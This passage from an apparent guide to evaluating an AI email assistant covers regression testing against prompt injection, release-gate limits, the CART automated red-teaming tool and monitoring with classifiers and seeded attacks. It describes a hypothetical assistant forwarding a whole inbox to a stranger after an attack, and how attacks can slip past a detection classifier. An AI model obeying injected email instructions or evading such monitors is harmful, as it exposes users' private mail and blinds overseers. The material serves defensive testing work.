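The exact test gives every case the same weight. Suppose that in 15 of the 16 new failures the assistant adds an odd word to a summary, and in the other it forwards the whole inbox to a stranger. That one failure is a good reason to block the release, even if the candidate had fixed all 10 old failures and had no other new ones, because a lower overall failure rate wouldn't help the client whose letters were exposed.

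The team should first confirm the failure by checking the mailbox and repeating the case. Even if the assistant forwards the inbox in only two of 20 further runs, the failure is real, and an attacker who can send many emails will eventually succeed.

Random outputs also complicate the comparison of totals. The exact test allows for them if the team runs each case once on each version, but the team can't tell from a single run which cases have become weaker. Running the current version twice shows how many results change by chance. If 18 cases change between those two runs, 20 changes after an update is not an unusual number, although a split of 16 in one direction and 4 in the other would still be suspicious.

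Repeated runs estimate each case's failure rate more precisely, but they don't count as new cases. The team should therefore run both versions equally often, calculate each case's failure rate on each version and analyse the 500 differences, one per case.

The deployer also has to set the number of runs in advance. If a tester reruns a failed case until it passes, a case that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. Chishti and colleagues saw outputs pass in one run and fail in another, and they leave open how many runs are enough.

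### Setting the gate

Chishti and colleagues propose a separate limit for each kind of risk, because a good overall score can hide a serious failure in one area. In their example, a programming assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, format all its structured output correctly and produce no security violations. They chose their limits by intuition, and Zhou sets none. A deployer has to derive limits from the harm each failure could do, as organisations do under ISO/IEC 42001.

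The email team might use these limits, with invented results for the candidate:

| Measure | Limit | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | None in 20 runs of each of 40 severe cases | One case fails twice | Blocked |
| Core suite | At most 5% of attacks succeed, with no clear rise | 4.4%, up from 2.0% | Blocked |
| New attacks | At most 10% succeed | 7 of 100 | Pass |
| False refusals | At most 3% of legitimate requests | 2% | Pass |
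| Task completion | At least 90% of legitimate tasks | 94% | Pass |

The core suite has both a fixed limit and a comparison with the current version. Without the comparison, the candidate's 4.4% would pass, and a series of small regressions could raise the rate to 5% without anyone having to explain them. The fixed limit is needed because a poor system could otherwise keep passing the comparison without improving.

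False refusals and task completion need separate limits because an assistant can accept a request and then fail the task. Each limit also needs enough test cases, or a weak system could pass by luck.

The team keeps the core suite unchanged so that it can compare results over several years. But developers gradually tune the system to these cases, so a low attack success rate on them becomes less informative. The team also uses a different set of new attacks for every release and runs it on both the current release and the candidate, because a 7% success rate against the candidate alone could mean that the candidate is strong or that this month's attacks are weak. The team then adds the successful new attacks to the regression suite and reports their results separately from those of the original core.

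Adding limits to a release gate causes more false alarms. If a gate has ten independent limits, and each has a 5% chance of blocking a version that is no worse than the last, the gate will block about 40% of such versions. The team can retest borderline results on fresh cases, provided that it has defined "borderline" in writing beforehand and the definition excludes confirmed severe failures.

### CART: searching for the next cases

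The set of new attacks needs regular additions. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Microsoft Research that chooses each test based on earlier results. One model, the Challenger, writes a test, often by adapting a case from a public benchmark. The system under test responds, and a judge model scores the response. The tool then saves the result and selects the next area to test.

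To select it, CART draws a random number for each risk category from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

where n is the number of tests so far and f the number of failures. It tests the category with the highest draw. A category with eight failures in ten tests gets draws of about 0.75 on average, and one with no failures in ten gets about 0.08. An untested category can draw anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so it still gets a chance. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found nothing. A failure then appeared in the 13th, and CART spent 58 of the remaining 87 tests on the two weakest categories.

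Zhang and colleagues compared CART with a plain replay of the same benchmark cases on seven models. CART found a higher failure rate on every model with a replay result, and the gap was largest for agents with tools. They published the full results for one model, Kimi K2.6. Replay found failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the judge, while CART's rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on which models served as Challenger and judge.

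A CART failure rate would make a poor limit for a release gate because it varies so much. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. It also depends on which areas the search tests, because CART deliberately returns to weak ones. The rate counts invented facts and needless refusals as failures, as well as successful attacks.

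The individual findings are more useful for a release decision. CART records each test with its source, the response and the judge's reasons, so a person can check it and save it as a regression case. Zhang and colleagues suggest short runs during development and longer ones before a release. The email team could run equal numbers of tests on the current version and the candidate, pool the confirmed attacks and replay them all on both. Searching for attacks only on the candidate would bias the comparison against it, because every attack in the pool would have been selected because it worked on the candidate.

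Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether repairs based on CART's findings make a system more resistant. They propose testing this in future work, with held-out cases and a new search after the repair.

### Monitoring after release

Once a version is live, the team gets evidence from five sources, each of which misses something:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known test inputs, run on a schedule | A change in how the live system handles saved cases | New attacks |
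| Classifier alerts | Attacks that the classifier recognises | Attacks that it doesn't |
| Review of randomly sampled traffic | Attacks that raised no alert | Rare attacks |
| User reports | Harm that users notice | Harm that they don't, such as a secretly forwarded email |
| Incident records | How an attack got through, and whether similar ones recur | Attacks that nobody has discovered |

Zhou would also track refusal rates and the mix of requests, and alert the team when a saved test that used to pass starts failing. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, recommends automated scans after every deployment and on a schedule, because untested controls "degrade quietly". AWS sells tools for such scans, but the advice fits the unannounced changes that Chishti and colleagues describe.

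Alerts are the easiest of these sources to misread. Leaving false alarms aside,

number of alerts = number of attacks × share of attacks detected.

Suppose the email assistant's classifier raised 800 alerts last month and 400 this month. The team can investigate by sending 200 known attacks through the live system to a test mailbox, where they can do no harm. These seeded attacks have a known total, so the team can measure the share that the classifier catches:

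| Situation | Real attacks | Share detected | Alerts | Seeded attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 160 of 200 |
| Fewer attacks | 500 | 80% | 400 | About 160 |
| Weaker classifier | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | About 80 |
| Half the attackers switch to a method it can't detect | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | About 160 |

If the classifier catches only about 80 of the seeded attacks, it has become weaker, perhaps because somebody changed a threshold or a new mail format hides part of the text. If it still catches about 160, it works as well as before on known attacks. In that case, attacks may really have fallen, or the classifier may be missing a new method completely, as in the last row. Seeded attacks can't distinguish between these two situations unless they include the new method.

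Reviewing a random sample of unflagged emails can help here. If the firm receives 100,000 emails a month, the 600 missed attacks in the last row are 0.6% of them, and a sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding a few would not establish a trend, since the classifier also missed 200 attacks last month. But a reviewer who reads them may recognise the new method, and the team can then add it to the seeded attacks.

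The seeded attacks have to reach the classifier the same way real ones do. If the mail server blocks them first, the mailbox stays safe and the test seems to pass, although the classifier never processed them. AWS advises recording which mechanism should detect each test attack, which would expose this mistake. The team should also seed some harmless emails, because a drop in alerts may only mean that the classifier raises fewer false alarms. The team has to label all the seeded emails in its own records and exclude them from the monthly alert count, without giving the classifier any sign that they are seeded.
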